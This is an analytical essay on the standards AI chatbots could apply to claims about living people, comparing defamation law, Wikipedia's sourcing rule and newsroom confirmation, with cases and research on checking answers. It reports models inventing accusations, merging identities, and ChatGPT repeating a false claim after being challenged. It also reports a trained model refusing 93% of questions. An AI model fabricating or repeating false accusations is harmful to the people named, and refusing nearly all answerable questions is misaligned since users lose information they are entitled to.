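Six cases show how legal, encyclopedic and newsroom standards differ. Four are errors about real people. ChatGPT accused Mark Walters of embezzlement, Google stated that James Keene was serving life in prison and that Dave Barry was dead, and some models gave Martin Monperrus the wrong doctoral supervisor. The other two are invented, and in both the damaging statement is true. In one, only a tabloid reported that a senator hit an employee. In the other, a court convicted a landlord of fraud, but no journalist wrote about it.

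The defamation-grade column follows American law and assumes that nobody has complained to the company yet.

| Statement | Defamation-grade | Encyclopedia-grade | Confirmation | True information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented embezzlement charge | Allows it | Stops it | Stops it | Real lawsuits that no reliable source has covered |
| False life sentence | Allows it | Stops it | Stops it | Little, as most life sentences probably make the news |
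| False death | Allows it | Stops it, unless a reliable newspaper has made the same mistake | Stops it | Deaths that nobody has confirmed |
| Wrong doctoral supervisor | Allows it | Allows it until someone challenges it | Stops it | Many correct details of people's careers |
| True allegation, tabloid only | Allows it unless responsible staff seriously doubt it | Stops it | Stops it until someone confirms it | The allegation |
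| True conviction, court records only | Allows it after a reasonable identity check | Stops it | Allows it once the court confirms who was convicted | The conviction, under the encyclopedia-grade standard |

A search for a reliable source would have found nothing to support the charge against Walters, and Riehl disproved it with one phone call. But if the foundation really had sued Walters and no newspaper had reported it, a model that followed Wikipedia's rule would have left the lawsuit out, because a court filing alone can't support a claim about a living person, while a reporter could have confirmed it with the court clerk.

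Checking Barry's details against his namesake's would probably have prevented that error, but not the false obituary of Katharine Sergava, which a respected newspaper had already published.

Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy requires a source for anything that people have challenged or are likely to challenge. Hardly anyone disputes the name of a doctoral supervisor, so under this policy the wrong names given for Monperrus's supervisor could have stood until he objected. A newsroom would want the name right, but a model that had to confirm every such detail with a university would give almost no details of anyone's career.

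In the last two cases, the encyclopedia-grade standard blocks only true statements, but a developer has to choose its rule before it knows which tabloid stories are true. If nine in ten accusations that appear only in tabloids are true, repeating them all would mean one false accusation for every nine true ones, while a 98% confidence threshold would allow only about one for every 50. Court records are much more reliable, and the main danger is attaching a conviction to the wrong landlord. Comparing addresses and ages would prevent most of those errors while still allowing the model to report the conviction.

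English law would change several of these results. The speaker has to prove that a damaging statement is true, so a careful developer would leave out the claims about Walters and Keene, and probably the tabloid's story too. The developer could still mention the landlord's conviction, which it can prove.

### Where the law and Wikipedia's rule diverge

The two standards agree most about unsourced accusations against private people. If a chatbot invents a suspension for Maren Oldcastle, Wikipedia's rule excludes the claim, and a court could well find that a reasonable company would have run a search first. Volokh notes in The Volokh Conspiracy that almost all American states require negligence for liability, even when a false statement concerns a purely private matter. A company that searches properly and finds a reliable report about the right person will therefore usually satisfy both standards.

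Wikipedia's rule is stricter about public figures than American law, which barely protects them until somebody complains. It is also clearer about accurate facts that become false when combined. Microsoft's Bing merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) quotes the summary, which introduced the educator and then, after the word "However", gave the terrorist's 18-year prison sentence. Each half was accurate about one of the men, but Wikipedia's ban on combining sources would have kept the summary out. The educator sued, but the court sent the case to arbitration in October 2024 without deciding what care Microsoft should have taken.

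The law is stricter than Wikipedia's sourcing rule when a reputable source is wrong and somebody proves it. Suppose a regional newspaper reports that the licensing board suspended Oldcastle. She sends the chatbot's developer a letter from the board showing that it didn't, but the newspaper leaves its article up. The claim still has a reliable published source, so Wikipedia's rule allows it, perhaps with her denial attached. In court, the letter would count heavily against a developer whose model kept repeating the claim.

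Quinn Emanuel points out that courts typically judge fault at the time of publication, so a later complaint can't make an earlier statement careless. This rule helps a chatbot company much less than a newspaper that printed a story once, because the model writes the claim again for each user. Each repetition after a complaint is a new publication by a company that has already been warned.

Attributing the claim to the newspaper may not protect the company either. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) explains that in England, anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its author. American law has privileges for repeating some accusations, but Volokh, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy, describes them as narrow.

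European courts have considered how notice, meaning being told about a harmful statement, affects a search engine's liability. In one case, Google's autocomplete had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after a businessman's name. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google did not have to filter suggestions in advance, but once it knew about a false one, it had to act and prevent similar ones (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024, *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*). English decisions conflict. A judge held in 2009 that Google was not the publisher of its automated search snippets, even after notice, but the Court of Appeal later held that notice could make Google a publisher of material it hosted. Binns and Edwards think the 2009 ruling is now a questionable precedent.

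The Wikimedia Foundation, which publishes Wikipedia, also lost a libel case in Portugal in August 2025, according to Pirate Wires' *Wikipedia Loses Major EU Speech Battle* (2025).

### Is the legal minimum enough?

Someone who thinks existing defamation law is enough to govern what language models say about living people has to believe that the law can deal with machines, that it balances reputation fairly against free speech, and that stricter rules would do more harm than good.

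Dickinson (2026) makes a good case for the first premise in *Law Proofing the Future*. Liability for defamation has always depended on publication and fault, not on whether the defendant composed the words. A court can therefore treat a carelessly designed model much as it treats a careless reporter, without new legislation.

Dickinson supports the third premise with the history of the elevator. Courts required reasonable care with early elevators, as they did with everything else. Legislatures wrote detailed rules that became outdated, such as a Minnesota law that required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. This is a reasonable warning about statutes, but it applies much less to rules that companies adopt for themselves, because a developer can change its own rules quickly. Dickinson is writing about what lawmakers should do and doesn't argue that a company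 has done enough once nobody can sue it.

In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) propose making the law more lenient towards companies. They want "breathing space" for hallucinations, which they consider inevitable and sometimes desirable. In return, companies would have to warn users about hallucinations and keep search records for a limited time. A company that did both would count as a distributor, like a bookshop, which is usually liable only if it knew or should have known that it was selling something defamatory. The records would help Oldcastle more than the warning, because they could prove that a patient had read the false claim about a suspension.

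The second premise, about balance, is the weakest. Binns and Edwards object that libel law focuses on damages and does little to prevent further falsehoods. It also can't deter a company if the people harmed never learn of the accusation.

Some errors are also too small for a lawsuit. Binns found that a clickbait website had quoted him on whether AI could replace the actor who played Hagrid in the Harry Potter films. He had never spoken to the site, which also placed him at Cambridge instead of Oxford. A language model had apparently invented the quotation. The quotation probably did him little harm, so a developer that cares only about liability has little reason to prevent similar errors.

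Supporters of the legal minimum can also appeal to the concern for free speech behind *Sullivan*. Volokh worries that companies will limit what their models say about named people, even when it is true. He adds that companies may be unable to buy liability insurance, and that the richest could survive without it but new rivals might not.

These are good reasons to limit damages, but weaker reasons for a company not to check accusations voluntarily. Editors have always decided what to leave out, and nobody thinks this violates free speech. If the company checks badly, users still lose true information, which is the loss shown in the table. Volokh answers the economic objection by pointing out that the law doesn't encourage innovation by exempting makers of driverless cars from liability. He also considers the reply that car crashes do worse harm than lies, and concludes that negligence liability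 for AI companies is a hard call.

### Holding models to Wikipedia's rule

People look each other up in chatbots as they would in an encyclopedia. A chatbot's answer has no human author whose reliability they could judge, but if it cites a source, they can judge that instead. If Jimmy Wales was right that no information is better than false information, a model should leave out any contentious claim it can't source.

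No legal or journalism scholar seems to have proposed Wikipedia's whole rule for language models. Wachter and colleagues come fairly close. They think the duties of libraries and archives are the most promising model for a general duty of truthfulness in European law, because people use language models to answer questions of fact. They propose a legal duty to minimise "careless speech", meaning falsehoods that are seldom libellous but whose harm builds up over time. Developers would have to draw on diverse sources instead of whatever is most frequent in the training text, and report how they did so.

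This duty would cover the error about Monperrus's supervisor, which defamation law does not cover. It doesn't include Wikipedia's main requirement, to remove unsourced contentious claims. *Redefining Defamation* proposes holding developers at fault for training models on unreliable sources. That could reduce the gossip that models repeat, but a model trained only on good newspapers could still falsely state that someone was suspended.

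A model that follows Wikipedia's rule will inherit the slant of its sources. A model without the rule has also learned from many of the same newspapers, but its answers don't show which ones. Naming the source at least lets readers give it less weight. Wachter and colleagues want a variety of sources partly so that no single company or institution decides what is true. For accusations, a developer could require reports from outlets with different political leanings, though this would exclude true stories that only one side investigated.

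The greater loss would be of information about subjects on which little has been published. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) examines an encyclopedia that language models write from what they learned in training, moving outward from each subject to related ones. In a check of 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects, the share supported by evidence fell from 94% to 56% as the subjects became more remote, while the share contradicted by evidence stayed under 2%. Over 40% of the claims about the most remote subjects therefore had no evidence either way, and a rule that required a source for every claim would delete them.

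*LLMPEDIA* interprets this to mean that the model isn't making more false claims about remote subjects, and that the available evidence doesn't cover what the model has learned. That doesn't follow, because an invented suspension of Oldcastle would also have no evidence for or against it. The deleted claims could be mostly true or mostly false.

How much a developer must discard also depends heavily on which sources count. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty et al., 2026) checked the claims in model-written biographies against both web search results and the subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, so a developer that accepted only Wikipedia would discard more than half of the claims it could have sourced elsewhere. Wikipedia's editors avoid much of this loss by requiring sources only for claims that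 somebody might dispute, and a developer could do the same.

### Confirming grave claims

Newsrooms confirm deaths with people who would know, because newspapers copy each other's mistakes. A false report of a conviction can do more lasting damage than a false report of a death, which the person can disprove by showing they are alive. It seems inconsistent to check a death with the family but accept a single website as the source for a conviction.

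This position has even less published support than the one based on Wikipedia's rule. Quinn Emanuel advises anyone who publishes an AI-generated factual claim to verify it independently first and document how. That is newsroom practice, but it makes the user responsible for checking. It protects Oldcastle if a reporter follows the advice, but not if a patient reads the accusation and publishes nothing.

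The usual objection is scale. Volokh observes that a reporter can take extra care over the facts of one story, while an AI company might not be able to. At the made-up rates used earlier, people ask OpenAI's models 12 million questions a week about private people. If one answer in 100 would contain a grave claim, and each took 20 minutes to confirm, the company would need 1,000 full-time staff, which a company with over a billion users could afford. Delay is a greater problem, because a patient won't wait two days for an answer about a physiotherapist.

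Phone calls would also reveal what users ask. A newspaper that calls Oldcastle about a conviction is preparing to print something, so she has good reason to want the call. If a chatbot company calls her, she learns that somebody has been asking about her past, and in a small practice she might guess who. Software can check official registers without alerting her.

Some people would object that a private conversation shouldn't have to meet the standard of a newspaper's front page. In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh describes a legal parallel to his "first stab" argument. The law protects people who report even mistaken suspicions to the police, because the police will investigate before anyone acts.

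But he points out that the protection for complaints to the authorities comes with safeguards. Officials can punish deliberate lies and strike false statements from the record, and the accused can answer at a hearing. A private conversation with a chatbot has none of these safeguards, so it is arguably more dangerous to Oldcastle than a front-page news story.

### A standard that rises with gravity and obscurity

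The fourth position is that a model should require more evidence for an accusation of theft than for a birthplace, and more for an accusation against Oldcastle than for one against a senator. The first part follows from the threshold formula, under which more confidence is needed when an error would do more harm. The second part rests on the reasoning in *Gertz* that private people are less able to answer a falsehood, and on the scarcity of published material that could expose an error about them.

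Volokh comes closest to proposing the part about the gravity of an allegation. In The Volokh Conspiracy, he suggests that a reasonable design might automatically recheck an answer when software detects that it probably alleges misconduct. He also suggests that if a company can't check quotations, its models could stop using quotation marks, which tell readers that the words are real. He offers these as precautions that a plaintiff might say a negligent company omitted, not as a complete standard for models.

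He also raises an objection to the part about obscurity. A reporter usually knows whether the subject is a public official, but an AI "likely can't reliably tell", so a company that wanted to protect private people might also weaken its model's answers about officials.

The simplest solution is for developers to require the same evidence for every accusation of crime, without classifying the person accused. They would need a reliable source that supports the accusation and enough matching details to identify the person. A senator's indictment will easily meet this standard, but a charge against Oldcastle will meet it only if the report also gives her town, profession or age. The rule holds back more claims about obscure people because there is less evidence about them.

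Gravity is also difficult to detect. A program that looks for misconduct would flag the claims about Walters and Keene but miss the statement that Barry had died, because it contains no accusation, so deaths need their own category. The program might also miss an insinuation such as "several patients have stopped seeing her". A developer could train it on examples like this, but it would then flag some harmless sentences and slow down the answers that contain them.

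The most uncomfortable objection is that obscure wrongdoers would benefit. The landlord's fraud conviction appears in no newspaper, so a rule that required press coverage would keep it from a prospective tenant who needs the warning. If the rule accepts official records after an identity check, the tenant can learn of the conviction. That rule would still not warn tenants about a fraudulent landlord who has never been prosecuted, and a standard based on evidence can do little about such cases.

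### What software can check before an answer

Every standard above the legal minimum requires checking the answer before the user sees it. A program can compare each claim in a draft with the evidence, much as the biography graders do, and remove those that fail.

The comparison needs at least three possible results. *LLMpedia* (2026), an earlier paper on the model-written encyclopedia, instructs its checker to label each claim supported, refuted or insufficient. "Refuted" requires evidence that contradicts the claim, such as a different founding date. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the label is always "insufficient". Without this rule, the checker would report too many claims as false. For an accusation against Oldcastle, a chatbot should treat "refuted" and "insufficient" alike and leave the claim out. If the patient asks about the accusation directly, the chatbot should distinguish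 the two, because "I found no record of a suspension" and "the board has denied suspending her" are different answers.

Researchers have also tried giving AI agents the working methods of human fact-checkers. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) supplies them with written guides to ranking sources in four tiers, deciding whether sources are independent, handling denials and tracing quotations to original transcripts. Much of this overlaps with Wikipedia's policy and newsroom practice, so developers don't need to invent their rules from scratch.

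*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports a test of such checks in which a model judged 293 claims from three collections and got 220 right. A final set of rules then changed 24 of its verdicts to "not enough information". Ten of these changes removed a correct verdict, five fixed a wrong one and nine made no difference to accuracy, which left 215 correct verdicts, or 73%. In total, 34 claims that were clearly true or clearly false ended up as "not enough information", although the system had gathered complete evidence for 33 of them.

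Much of this caution would do little harm in a chatbot. In the collection of real-world claims, the system failed to decide on 19 false claims and four true ones. A fact-checking site would want to debunk the false ones, but a chatbot deciding whether to repeat an accusation would leave them out anyway, so it would lose only the four true ones. The other 44 errors across the three collections are more worrying, because they could include false claims that the system accepted. The test also did not cover private people, about whom there is much less evidence.

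Checking a claim is useful only if the software also confirms that it is about the right person. Amatya and colleagues found that 36% of the biographies from one model contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. When asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead, and most of the claims passed the factual check. The same error would attribute another woman's conviction to Oldcastle, with an accurate citation.

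Amatya and colleagues reproduced five published methods for training models to be accurate, which could reduce the need to check their answers. None clearly improved on the untrained model when they compared all five on the same tests. One method's published score on short questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7% in their measurement, but that score excluded refusals, and the trained model refused 93% of the questions. It answered two of 500 correctly, down from nine before training. Developers should therefore count correct answers lost as well as errors avoided. The comparison used a small model from 2024, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

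*Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) scores biographies of officials in a way that does this. The researchers pool claims from several biographies, including Wikipedia's, verify them, and then measure both how many of a biography's claims are correct (precision) and how many of the verified claims it includes (recall). The combined score is

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

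A biography with five correct claims out of a possible 20, and no false ones, has perfect precision but a combined score of only 40%. One with 16 correct claims and four false ones scores 80%. The measure helps find an overcautious model, but it gives the same weight to a wrongly reported conviction as to a wrongly reported birthplace, so a developer would need to count accusations separately.

Asking a model to reconsider is less dependable than checking sources, because the model may repeat a false claim instead of withdrawing it. Volokh writes in The Volokh Conspiracy that he asked GPT-4 for law professors convicted of crimes, and it named one who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations. It withdrew the claim and apologised when he asked for more detail. But ChatGPT repeated its accusation against Walters when Riehl objected to it.

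A model with retrieval can already open every link it cites, check whether a quoted sentence appears on the page, compare ages and towns, and search for a later report that prosecutors dropped a charge. It can also compare a draft with a list of disputed claims. The wording of the cited page matters too. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* describes two American suits, by its count the eighth and ninth large libel model claims, that allege mischaracterisation rather than outright invention.

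People still have to assess the evidence that software can't. If Oldcastle sends a letter from the licensing board and the newspaper stands by its story, somebody has to ask the board whether the letter is genuine. Somebody also has to decide whether a tabloid's anonymous witness is believable, or whether two newspapers spoke to the same source. A company can do this work once for each disputed claim and apply the result to every later answer. Until its staff have decided, the model can leave the accusation out.
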